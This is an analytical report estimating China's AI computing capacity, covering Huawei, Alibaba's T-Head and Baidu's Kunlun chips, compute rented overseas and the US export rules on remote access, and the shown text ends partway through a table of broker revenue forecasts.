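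Huawei's chips supply more compute inside China than any other part of the fleet. Its 1.25 million Ascend chips equal about 701,000 H100e, or 39% of the compute inside the country. The 910C provides 71% of that, because ChinaTalk rates it at 0.77 H100e, compared with 0.34 for the 910B. If the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers concluded, Huawei's total falls to about 592,000 H100e.

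Huawei shipped about 560,000 more cards in the first half of 2026, based on its 28% share of IDC's total of 2.008 million. If they had the same mix of models as the 2025 shipments, they would add 290,000 to 410,000 H100e. Assuming ChinaTalk's count ends with 2025, Huawei had shipped about 1.8 million Ascends by mid-2026, worth roughly 1.0 million to 1.1 million H100e. The first-half shipments alone provide at least 1.8 times as much compute as all the chips T-Head and Kunlunxin had shipped by early 2026, even at the higher ratings for those two companies' chips.

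The four hyperscalers own only some of these chips. Epoch has found no evidence of significant Ascend sales abroad, so it assigns all the chips to Chinese customers as a group, without a breakdown by customer. Huawei keeps some for its own cloud. The Horinger site, at about 81,000 H100e, accounts for 7% to 8% of the mid-2026 total.

### Compute rented outside China

Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's estimate, with a 90% range from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk simulated this total too, using tender documents and press reports to set ranges for the clusters that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then added a multiplier for sites that nobody has found. The largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian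 state next to Singapore.

Three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026). Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia. Together, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026.

In ChinaTalk's newer model, China rents about 1.2 million H100e, or a fifth of its compute. This implies a total of around 6 million, more than double the April estimate. Compute inside China would have had to rise from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, more than known shipments can explain. At the average ratings estimated for 2025, the 2 million cards IDC counted in the first half of 2026 would add only 0.5 million to 0.8 million. More powerful chips and further smuggling could account for some of the difference,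 but much of it probably comes from the change of model, so the two totals do not show how fast China's compute grew during 2026.

Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad because US rules did not make clear whether this was allowed. The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Chip imports then surged in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In May 2026, BIS (2026) restated in guidance that exporters need a licence when chips are for Chinese-headquartered companies, including outside China.

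BIS addressed renting directly in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company a significant volume of compute. If an existing data centre starts to serve such a company, its owner or operator needs a licence too. BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

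According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a significant volume means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the export score on which an H20 rates 2,368. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting a large cluster between neighbouring buildings would not avoid the rule.

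BIS also made exporters obtain licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts US-headquartered buyers if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

The rule has two gaps that matter for the hyperscalers. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank and suggest products, posts and videos for users. ByteDance's apps rely on these systems, and ChinaTalk thinks ByteDance is the unnamed short-video company that provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites. The exemption doesn't cover generating content, so BIS would have to check what a tenant's chips are doing to enforce that limit. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres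 inside the US, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. That position could make data-centre owners more cautious about existing contracts than the 90-day grace period suggests. In early November, Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

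Strict enforcement would raise the in-house share even if no company installed another in-house chip. In the April figures, removing all the rented compute would raise T-Head's and Kunlunxin's share from 3.4% to 5.3%.

### What Epoch AI counts as China's compute

Epoch's data on chip owners shows a much smaller Chinese fleet because its "China" category covers less. The category consists of legal Nvidia sales since 2022, which Epoch puts at 400,000 H100e, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips. Counting the Ascends as 700,000 H100e gives a total of about 1.1 million, or 5.5% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch had counted worldwide by April 2026.

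Epoch's China category has left out in-house chips as well as smuggled and rented compute. As of July 2026, Huawei and Cambricon were the only Chinese designers in Epoch's sales data, which had no figures for T-Head or Kunlunxin. Dividing T-Head's compute by Epoch's figure for China would therefore overstate T-Head's share, because that figure excludes T-Head's own chips.

In October 2026 Epoch released a tracker that uses customs records and Chinese production data instead. It puts about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 in China and 72% in the US. Most of the gap between 5.5% and 10% seems to exist because the two figures count different chips. The 5.5% is 1.1 million H100e out of 20 million. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's 204,000 H100e for the other Chinese designers, including T-Head and Kunlunxin, brings the total to about 1.96 million H100e,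 or 9.8%. The match is only rough because the tracker covers several more months of shipments.

### Estimating the total from demand

A second ChinaTalk author started from the work China's chips do and arrived at almost the same total as the shipment count. The two did not compare numbers until they had finished. ChinaTalk built the estimate in these steps:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips busy with inference at any moment | 237,000 |
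| Inference chips needed if each is busy 55% of the time | 431,000 |
| Chips set aside for training | 128,000 |
| Smallest fleet that could do all this work | 558,000 |
| Total fleet if 20% of it is in use | 2,800,000 |

Business customers' use of AI models is the largest identified part of inference, at about 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk extrapolated this figure from OpenAI's figures for its large customers, assuming Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. Recommendation systems take 30,000, and a miscellaneous group that includes surveillance, military and industrial uses takes 45,000. ChinaTalk has the least confidence in the miscellaneous figure. About 300 million casual users of chatbots and filters need only about 1,000.

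The training estimate starts from the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. ChinaTalk raised that by half to allow for under-reporting, then added up runs at five major companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent), ten mid-sized laboratories and several state bodies. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year and is in use 80% of that time provides 2,336 hours, so the work needs about 128,000 chips.

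The final step multiplies the result by five, based on a judgement that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any time. ChinaTalk considers 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the estimate between 5.6 million H100e (at 10%) and 1.9 million (at 30%). Almost any shipment count in that range would have seemed consistent with the demand estimate.

The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips ever bought that are working at a given moment, but applies it to 558,000 chips, a figure that already allows for idle time. The compute actually running is 237,000 H100e for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year). Dividing that 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published 2.8 million. The demand estimate is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million rather than, say, 2 million.

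A Chinese government figure provides a rough check on ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's shipment article cited a government speech giving the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If the figure is for 16-bit operations, at which an H100 reaches 0.989 petaflops, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate is 1.4 million without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them. This suggests that ChinaTalk's domestic estimate is about the right size, although the speech may define AI compute differently.

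### How the chips divide among the four firms

Epoch can estimate purchases by individual American companies because analysts have counted them. Omdia, for example, put Nvidia purchases in 2024 at 485,000 chips for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta. For China, Epoch groups all buyers as one owner, so it has no company-level figures for the A800, H800, H20 or Ascend.

US licence records give the clearest official split, but only for recent approvals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the number for four buyers. Business Today adds that Alibaba sought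 about 950,000 chips and that the other three received all they asked for.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD (carmaker) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All other buyers | about 2,250,000 | 607,000 |

All four named buyers are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. The 607,000 chips approved for other buyers could include some for ByteDance.

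Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia's H200 revenue from China implies sales of at most about 160,000 chips, less than a fifth of the approvals, and AMD would have to have sold a very large number to make up the difference. The approvals are therefore better evidence of what the US would let each firm buy than of what the firm owns.

Even so, one round of Nvidia licences, if fully delivered, could add much of the compute that either company's chip subsidiary had ever produced, or more. If all the approved chips were H200s, Alibaba's 75,000 would add about 75,000 H100e. ChinaTalk puts all 470,000 chips that T-Head had sold by early 2026, to Alibaba and everyone else, at 70,500 H100e, or 94,000 at the higher rating of 0.20. Baidu's 43,000 would add about 43,000 H100e, compared with 25,800 to 70,000 for every Kunlun chip shipped by then.

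The best evidence of the firms' capacity abroad is what they have tried to obtain. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would provide about as much compute as China's entire rented pool, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned all those applications without a decision. Alibaba's requests in the table may include some of these chips.

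## How much of Alibaba's compute runs on T-Head chips?

In mid-2026, T-Head chips probably supplied about 30% of the AI compute that Alibaba owned in China. The plausible range is wide, from about 14% to just under half, because Alibaba reports how many chips T-Head has shipped but not how many Nvidia and Huawei chips it holds. T-Head's share of the compute that Alibaba added during 2026 was probably higher, at 40% to 50%.

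### What Alibaba has disclosed

In January 2026, when T-Head first described the Zhenwu 810E on its website, 聯合新聞網's *阿里 AI 黃金三角成形 晶片「真武810E」亮相 可用於人工智慧訓練及推理* reported that Alibaba Cloud ran several clusters of 10,000 Zhenwu cards and that the chips had more than 400 customers. In March, Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu told investors that T-Head had shipped a total of 470,000 AI chips as of February, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*.

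In April, Alibaba and the state-owned operator China Telecom announced a data centre in Shaoguan, Guangdong province, with 10,000 Zhenwu chips. They plan to expand it to 100,000, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The first 10,000 are less than 2% of what T-Head has shipped, but the full 100,000 would take more than four months of output at the pace IDC recorded in early 2026.

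On 13 May, Alibaba (2026) announced that more than 100,000 Zhenwu chips were running on its public cloud, where any customer can rent them. Later that month it raised its figure for total shipments to more than 560,000. T-Head still used that figure on 18 July, when it open-sourced its chip software, according to IT之家's *阿里平头哥真武 AI 芯片累计出货超 56 万片，开源 T-Head SAIL 软件栈* (2026).

Alibaba has since updated the number of customers but not the number of chips. Zhenwu chips had served more than 650 customers on Alibaba Cloud by early August, according to Statementdog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In November, Wu told investors that shipments of systems built on the newer M890 were rising, but the prepared remarks in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026) include no new chip total.

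T-Head's listing application, which Alibaba announced on 10 November according to CNA, is confidential, so it has not filled the gap either. Hong Kong prospectuses normally show how much a company sells to its largest customers and to its parent. T-Head's prospectus could therefore provide the first direct measure of how much of its output Alibaba buys.

### Does 560,000 fit IDC's count?

IDC counted about 265,000 T-Head cards in 2025, so the other 295,000 of the 560,000 total must have shipped before 2025 or in the first months of 2026. IDC counted about 140,000 in the first half of 2026, or 23,000 a month. At that pace, T-Head would have shipped about 105,000 in 2026 by mid-May, leaving 190,000 for the years before 2025. Using the February total of 470,000 instead leaves about 158,000 for those years, after subtracting 265,000 for 2025 and 47,000 for January and February.

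That is a lot of chips for a new product line, but it is possible. Wu told investors in March 2026 that T-Head had commercialised its chips "over the past two years", according to The Low Down's translation in *alibaba q3 fy2026 earnings call transcript* (2026). If shipments began in March 2024, T-Head would have needed to ship 16,000 to 19,000 chips a month for the rest of that year, compared with 22,000 a month in 2025. Production would have had to start at close to full volume, but output of a new chip usually builds up slowly. Alibaba may have installed some chips before T-Head began selling to outsiders, which would spread the shipments over a longer period.

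IDC may also have missed some of the 2025 chips, since a subsidiary can supply its parent without going through the distributors and server makers that trackers survey. Alibaba's own totals, which rose by 90,000 between February and 20 May, slightly support this explanation. T-Head was shipping about 34,000 chips a month if the earlier count was taken at the end of February, nearly 50% more than IDC's average, but about 25,000 a month, close to IDC's average, if it was taken at the start.

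T-Head's revenue fits the slower pace better. At 10 billion yuan a year, 265,000 chips would bring in at most about 38,000 yuan ($5,500) each, less than half of what an H20 cost in 2025. At 34,000 chips a month, the maximum would be about 25,000 yuan ($3,600). But Alibaba may pay its subsidiary very little, which would make T-Head's revenue a poor measure of how many chips it sells.

陳 (2026), in *百納秒超低時延！阿里雲峰會重磅發布平頭哥真武M890晶片 性能是前一代的3倍*, cites IDC for more than 600,000 cumulative Zhenwu shipments by the end of March, which is higher than Alibaba's own figure of 560,000. Subtracting IDC's 265,000 for 2025 and about 70,000 for the first quarter of 2026 would leave about 265,000 shipped before 2025, as many as in all of 2025. So many early shipments are hard to reconcile with a two-year-old product, and Alibaba has no obvious reason to understate its shipments, so the estimates below use 560,000.

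The uncertainty over shipping dates has little effect on the installed stock, because chips shipped in 2024 and 2025 would all still be running. It matters more for the additions in a given year.

### What "60% external" means

Alibaba says more than 60% of T-Head's chips serve outside customers, a claim that is easy to misread. Taken literally, it means more than 336,000 of the 560,000 chips serve outside customers, leaving at most about 224,000 for Alibaba's own work.

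Most of the 336,000 could still be in Alibaba's data centres. Wu applied the percentage to deployments through Alibaba Cloud in AllMind's transcript, and later in the same call, in The Low Down's translation, to Alibaba's public and hybrid clouds together. Chips rented on the public cloud count as Alibaba's, but hybrid cloud also includes equipment reserved for one customer, which may be in the customer's own building.

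Other remarks also suggest that T-Head had sold few chips outright. 聯合新聞網 reported in January that T-Head mostly supplied computing through Alibaba's cloud. In May, an Alibaba executive said the company might sell T-Head servers to other data-centre operators as output grew, according to the transcript in Futu's *阿里巴巴2026財年Q4業績直播(即時傳譯)*. The 650 customers announced in August were "on Alibaba Cloud".

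The 100,000 chips on the public cloud suggest the opposite. If outside customers rented only those chips there, the other 236,000 of the 336,000 would have to be somewhere else, perhaps in customers' buildings. But "over 100,000" is a minimum, and Alibaba mentioned it together with more than 30 carmakers and autonomous-driving companies, so it may cover only the chips those companies use.

Some of the 236,000 may also be running Alibaba's own models. Alibaba sells access to its Qwen models through Model Studio, which charges per request, and Wu told investors that T-Head chips run part of that service. If Alibaba counts those chips as serving outside customers, the number of T-Head chips running Qwen could be well above 224,000, even though Alibaba's own staff and apps use no more than that.

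The in-house share depends on how many of the 560,000 chips are in Alibaba's data centres. The low case is 324,000, which assumes that all 236,000 are in customers' buildings. The high case is 550,000, which excludes only the 10,000 at Shaoguan, where it is unclear whether Alibaba or China Telecom owns the chips. The central case is 440,000, about halfway between.

### The stock in mid-2026

The best direct evidence comes from the May earnings call. An analyst asked how far T-Head chips had penetrated Alibaba Cloud, and the executive answered in Chinese that they were still a small part of what it had deployed. The interpreter called the ratio "relatively low", and both versions gave China's limited chip-making capacity as the reason. Futu's transcript is machine-generated, and "relatively low" may partly refer to T-Head's processors, storage and networking chips, which the answer also mentioned.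 Even so, the answer makes it very unlikely that T-Head supplied most of Alibaba's AI chips in May.

The estimate below puts a number on "a small part" by counting the AI chips that Alibaba owns in China, whether its own teams or its cloud customers use them. It leaves out chips abroad and leased capacity, although the same executive said Alibaba now leases a good deal of compute. It needs assumptions about three groups of chips from other companies.

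ChinaTalk counts 1.93 million older Nvidia chips (A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s) sold legally in China, or 440,000 H100e. Nobody has published Alibaba's share of them. Omdia's *Mainland China's Cloud Infrastructure Market Returns to Over 20% Growth* (2025) gives two indirect indicators for the second quarter of 2025. Alibaba had 34% of the country's cloud market, and it invested 38.6 billion yuan against Tencent's 17.9 billion. But cloud revenue leaves out the chips that ByteDance and others bought for their own apps, so 34% is probably too high for Alibaba's share of the chips. The central case uses 20%, with 30% and 15% as alternatives.

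**Other Nvidia cards.** Apart from the H20s sold in early 2025, IDC counted about 2.4 million Nvidia cards between January 2025 and June 2026. Their models are unknown, and ChinaTalk's count omits them. The estimate uses the H20's figure of 0.15 H100e for each card. Many may be cheaper cards that a hyperscaler would not want, so the central case assumes Alibaba got only 10% of them.

Huawei had shipped about 1.8 million Ascend chips by mid-2026, or about 1.05 million H100e. China Internet Watch's *Alibaba's AI cloud hits US$5B run rate* (2026) names Alibaba among the buyers but gives no quantity. The article is a weak source because it also puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, while IDC measured 34%. Alibaba competes with Huawei in cloud services and has its own chip, so the central case assumes that Alibaba bought only 5% of all Ascends.

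| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head chips in Alibaba's data centres | 324,000 | 440,000 | 550,000 |
| H100e per T-Head chip | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| Alibaba's portion of older Nvidia chips | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Alibaba's portion of other Nvidia cards | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Alibaba's portion of Ascends | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Chips from other companies | 1,240,000 | 716,000 | 446,000 |
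| T-Head compute, H100e | 49,000 | 77,000 | 110,000 |
| Compute from other companies' chips, H100e | 309,000 | 177,000 | 105,000 |
| **In-house share by units** | **21%** | **38%** | **55%** |
| **In-house share by compute** | **14%** | **30%** | **51%** |

The high case conflicts with the May answer, so at least one of its assumptions must be too favourable to T-Head. The upper limit is therefore a little under half. The Chinese wording, "a small part", also fits a figure below the central case better than one above it.

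Alibaba's Nvidia holdings affect the estimate most. Changing both Nvidia assumptions from their low-case to their high-case values, with everything else at its central value, moves the in-house share of compute from 23% to 36%. Changing the assumption about where the T-Head chips are located moves it from 24% to 35%, the Ascend assumption from 25% to 35%, and T-Head's rating from 27% to 33%. A company-level count of Nvidia purchases, like those Omdia has made for Microsoft and Meta, would therefore improve the estimate more than a better specification for the 810E.

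The estimate also leaves out smuggled compute and retired A100s, which have smaller effects in opposite directions. If Alibaba had access to 10% of the smuggled compute that ChinaTalk estimates, the central share would fall to 26%. If Alibaba had retired all its A100s, the share would rise to 32%. Alibaba's chief financial officer, Toby Xu, said in August that its AI servers have a useful life of five years, so the earliest A100s, from 2020 and 2021, are due for replacement.

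The true share may be below the central case, judging by Alibaba's spending. Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter, according to Statementdog, while T-Head's revenue was running at about 2.5 billion yuan a quarter in March. Even if Alibaba bought all of T-Head's chips, they would account for less than 4% of that spending.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 67.7 billion yuan also paid for buildings and ordinary processors. Alibaba attributed part of the increase to CPU purchases, the timing of orders and higher component prices. Some of the money also went abroad. Alibaba had recently opened data centres in South Korea, Japan, France and Malaysia, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba Cloud намерена всё больше полагаться на ИИ-чипы собственной разработки* (2026). T-Head's chips also appear to be cheap for the compute they provide. Each costs 38,000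 yuan and provides 0.175 H100e, so Alibaba pays about $31,000 per H100e, compared with about $76,000 for H20s. But unless very little of the 67.7 billion yuan was spent on AI chips in China, Alibaba was buying more from other companies than in the central case.

T-Head's share of compute also depends on whose use counts. If we count only Alibaba's own teams, and assume they use 224,000 T-Head chips and every chip Alibaba bought from other companies, the share falls to 18%. Outside customers certainly rent some of the Nvidia chips too, which would raise the share. If they rented the same proportion of every kind of chip, it would be 30% again.

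### The chips added in 2026

The table applies the same method to the first half of 2026, using IDC's counts for Nvidia and T-Head and its figure of 572,000 cards for Huawei, which Baptista and Pan reported. It keeps the earlier assumptions about where the T-Head chips went and how many of the other cards Alibaba bought. It counts each Nvidia card as 0.15 H100e and each Ascend as 0.625 H100e, the middle of the range for Huawei's 2025 shipments.

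| Added in the first half of 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head chips | 81,000 | 110,000 | 138,000 |
| Nvidia cards | 136,000 | 68,000 | 34,000 |
| Ascend chips | 57,000 | 29,000 | 11,000 |
| **In-house share by units** | **30%** | **53%** | **75%** |
| **In-house share by compute** | **18%** | **41%** | **69%** |

In the central case, T-Head chips made up just over half of the chips Alibaba added but only 41% of the compute, because the few Ascends supply nearly as much compute as all the T-Head chips. The high case is hard to believe. In August, Wu still described replacing purchased chips with Alibaba's own as a future step, according to ServerNews. In November, Wu contrasted Alibaba's growing use of domestic chips with what Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) calls its "previous reliance mainly on externally bought chips".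 Wu expected T-Head to supply the vast majority of new chips only after 2027.

The second half of 2026 is harder to estimate because Alibaba began offering the M890 at commercial scale in August, and Nvidia delivered H200s to China until it halted shipments in November.

The M890 could double T-Head's contribution without more chips. It would rate 0.61 H100e, more than three times the 810E's rating, if it runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. It probably does, because it directly supports formats from 32 bits down to 4, according to 陳. By September, systems linking many M890s were in large-scale use and running models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (赵, 2026). Neither Alibaba nor T-Head has published the M890's share of shipments.

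IDC expected total shipments in China to grow 19% in 2026, which implies about 2.75 million cards in the second half. If T-Head kept its 7% share, it would ship about 190,000 cards, about 150,000 of them to Alibaba's data centres under the central assumption. These estimates may be low, since Wu forecast "significant growth" in annual chip shipments in September, although supply limits were slowing Alibaba Cloud's expansion, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). If a third of the 150,000 cards were M890s, all 150,000 together would add about 48,000 H100e.

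If Alibaba bought as many Ascends and ordinary Nvidia cards as in the first half, plus 20% of roughly 120,000 H200s (about 24,000), it would add about 52,000 H100e from other companies. T-Head's share of the half-year's new compute would then be 48%. That share would fall to 32% if Alibaba received all 75,000 H200s that the US approved for it. If Alibaba received about 24,000 H200s but no M890s from T-Head, T-Head's share would be about 34%.

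## How much of Baidu's compute runs on Kunlun chips?

Baidu owns far fewer AI chips than Alibaba but probably gets a larger share of its compute from chips it designed. Kunlun chips provided roughly half of the AI compute that Baidu owned in China in mid-2026. The share could be anywhere from 20% to 75%, because Baidu hasn't published how many Kunlun chips it has installed or how many Nvidia chips it has.

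### How many Kunlun chips exist

Baidu's best-known deployment figure comes from April 2025, when Robin Li, its co-founder and chief executive, announced that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 P800s, the third generation of Kunlun chips. According to Samaa TV, Li said the cluster could support training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, or let a thousand customers adapt smaller models at once. Cloud customers may therefore use part of the cluster, but its chips count as Baidu's because Baidu runs it.

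That figure is now a minimum because shipments have continued. IDC counted 69,000 Kunlun cards shipped in 2024, according to Dolphin Research's investor analysis *Kunlun Chip IPO fast-tracks* (2026), and 116,000 in 2025. Kunlun's 4% share for the first half of 2026 equals 70,000 to 90,000 cards, depending on rounding. The total since the start of 2024 is about 265,000 cards.

Dolphin Research also says the 2024 figure was more than 8% of the Chinese market, which implies a market of fewer than 870,000 cards. China bought about a million H20s alone that year, so the 8% is probably a share of Chinese-designed cards. The 2024 count fits ChinaTalk's total of 200,000 Kunlun chips by early 2026, because IDC's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 185,000, which leaves 15,000 for older cards and the first weeks of 2026.

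Older Kunlun generations add little to Baidu's compute. Baidu had deployed more than 20,000 first-generation chips by the time it made Kunlunxin a separate company in 2021, according to uSMART's *百度(09888.HK)成立獨立芯片公司崑崙芯 估值130億人幣*. Kunlunxin has since discontinued the first two generations, and the oldest cards are due for replacement.

### What Baidu discloses about its own use

Baidu's strongest claim about its own use came in November 2025, when Shen Dou, who runs its AI cloud business, said the P800 was already handling "the vast majority" of the company's inference tasks (Liu, 2025, *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year*). Shen also sells P800 capacity to customers, which gives him a reason to promote the chip. He was describing the share of tasks rather than compute, and writing a long report may take thousands of times as much compute as classifying a search query.

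Other accounts from the same months give Nvidia a larger role. *Baidu's Kunlunxin Chips Power China's AI Hardware Push* (Ticong, 2025) described Ernie, Baidu's main AI model, as running on a mix of Kunlun chips and remaining Nvidia chips. In January 2026 the Czech financial site Patria.cz, relaying CNBC, reported that Baidu still relied heavily on Nvidia chips. Kunlun can run most inference while Nvidia chips do much of the training and serve some cloud customers.

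Baidu's 2026 results report its cloud revenue but don't break it down by chip. GPU Cloud revenue grew 283% in the year to the second quarter, according to ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026), and Baidu reported in November that it grew another 43% between the second and third quarters. With Nvidia chips scarce, Kunlun cards probably provided much of the added capacity. Higher prices and fuller use of existing chips would also raise revenue, so the growth rate doesn't show how many cards Baidu added.

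On the August earnings call, executives said that Kunlunxin had delivered several P800 clusters of around 10,000 cards each since 2025, for use in internet, finance, energy and manufacturing. Single deliveries ranged from dozens of cards to tens of thousands, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost. Three such clusters would make up 15% of the 196,000 cards that IDC counted between January 2025 and June 2026. The executives did not say whether any of the clusters belonged to Baidu.

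### Dividing revenue by cards

Kunlunxin's revenue could help show how many of its cards Baidu keeps and how many it sells. Reuters reported that Kunlunxin expected revenue of more than 3.5 billion yuan in 2025, with over half coming from outside customers. But Pandaily's *Baidu Plans Spin-Off of Kunlunxin Chip Unit for Independent Hong Kong Listing* puts outside customers at around 40% of the business, and in June 2026 The Straits Times still described Kunlunxin as mainly a supplier to Baidu.

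Dividing 3.5 billion yuan by IDC's 116,000 cards gives about 30,000 yuan ($4,300) per card. An H20 cost $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025, or roughly 70,000 to 90,000 yuan. The P800 should not be that much cheaper. Its rated speed is about the same as that of Nvidia's A800, which cost about $12,000 at Epoch's prices. Dolphin Research puts the P800's retail price at 84,000 yuan, also about $12,000, and its average selling price at 60,000 yuan.

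Low prices for Baidu itself would best explain the gap. If outside customers provided half of the revenue, 1.75 billion yuan, and paid 60,000 yuan a card, they would have bought about 29,000 cards. Baidu would have received the other 87,000 for the remaining 1.75 billion yuan, or about 20,000 yuan each.

Li has used the same number in public. A July 2026 DoNews column quotes Li comparing $10,000 for a bought chip with 20,000 yuan for one Baidu makes itself. The match suggests that Baidu gets its cards at about the cost of making them, but it isn't proof, because the column doesn't date the remark or name the chip.

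Low internal prices could also reconcile the two reports about outside customers. If those customers paid 40,000 yuan a card instead of 60,000, they would have bought about 44,000 cards with their half of the revenue, or 38% of the total. They could then account for over half of the revenue and about 40% of the cards. Under these assumptions, Baidu kept between 62% and 75% of the 2025 cards.

A large number of older, cheaper cards could also lower the average revenue per card, but the evidence for this is weaker. Dolphin Research says 2025 deliveries centred on the P800. If older cards had been holding down the average, it should have risen in 2025 as the P800 replaced them. TrendForce cites a report that Kunlunxin took in about 2 billion yuan in 2024, or about 29,000 yuan for each of IDC's 69,000 cards. On that figure, the average barely changed in 2025. But Dolphin Research puts 2024 revenue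 at 1 billion to 2 billion yuan, and at 1 billion the average would have doubled.

The revenue and card figures may also cover different sales. Kunlunxin often sells chips to server makers, which sell complete machines to the final buyer, so it might book a sale in one year while a tracker that surveys server makers counts the cards in the next. Kunlunxin won orders worth more than 1 billion yuan from suppliers to China Mobile, including H3C and ZTE, according to The Standard's *Baidu chip design unit Kunlunxin wins over 1 billion yuan orders*. At 60,000 yuan a card, 1 billion yuan would buy about 17,000 cards.

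Even the 3.5 billion yuan is uncertain, because it was a forecast in materials for investors. Reports of the same year's revenue vary almost fourfold:

| Source of the 2025 figure | Revenue (yuan) | Yuan per card, at 116,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by JPMorgan's forecast for 2026 | about 1.3 billion | 11,000 |
| Headline on DoNews, December 2025 | over 2 billion | 17,000 |
| Investor materials seen by Reuters | over 3.5 billion | 30,000 |
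| Wallstreetcn's *Baidu officially announced the "Kunlun Core Hong Kong Stock IPO* (2026) | about 5 billion | 43,000 |

JPMorgan's implied figure may be the lowest because the bank counted only sales outside the group, the only chip sales that appear in Baidu's consolidated accounts. It equals 37% of 3.5 billion yuan, close to the 40% that Pandaily reports for outside customers. Every revenue estimate in the table implies a price per card well below the H20's, so the puzzle remains whichever estimate is used.

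Dolphin Research estimates roughly 60,000 cards in 2025, about half of IDC's count, by dividing 3.5 billion yuan by an average price of 60,000 yuan per card. This assumes that Baidu paid the same average price as other buyers, so it is not an independent count. If Baidu paid less, the estimate misses many of the cards Baidu kept.

Kunlunxin's Hong Kong prospectus would answer most of this question, but the filing is still confidential. In May 2026 Kunlunxin also began preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, when Baidu's stake was 57.67%, according to DoNews. Bloomberg reported in November that the Hong Kong listing might be delayed until 2027 while Kunlunxin waited for approval from the Chinese securities regulator. Baidu denied the market rumours, according to The Standard. If Kunlunxin raises the reported $2 billion at the $50 billion valuation it is said to want, Baidu's stake would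 fall to about 55%, so Kunlun chips would still be in-house.

### The brokers' forecasts for 2026

Several brokers expected Kunlunxin's revenue to rise steeply in 2026. JPMorgan forecast that Baidu's chip sales would increase sixfold to about $1.1 billion, or 8 billion yuan, according to *China turns to Baidu's Kunlun as AI chip constraints intensify* (Chang and Li). Guosen Securities' *百度集团-SW（09888.HK）深度报告* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) forecast revenue of roughly 5 billion yuan in 2025 and 10 billion in 2026. Dolphin Research estimated that unfilled orders alone could bring in 8.4 billion yuan in 2026 if Samsung could manufacture enough chips.

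IDC's figures offer a check on these forecasts. The trackers counted about 80,000 Kunlun cards in the first half of 2026. If Kunlunxin keeps its 4% share and the market grows by 19% over the year, as IDC expects, it will ship about 110,000 more in the second half, making 190,000 for the year. The table compares this total with the number of cards each forecast requires.

| Forecast for 2026 | Revenue (yuan) | Cards needed at 30,000 yuan each | Cards needed at 60,000 yuan each |
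|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 8 billion | 267,000 | 133,000 |
| Dolphin Research | at least 8.4 billion | 280,000 | 140,000 |
| Guosen (Zhang and Liu) | about 10 billion | 333,000 | 167,000 |

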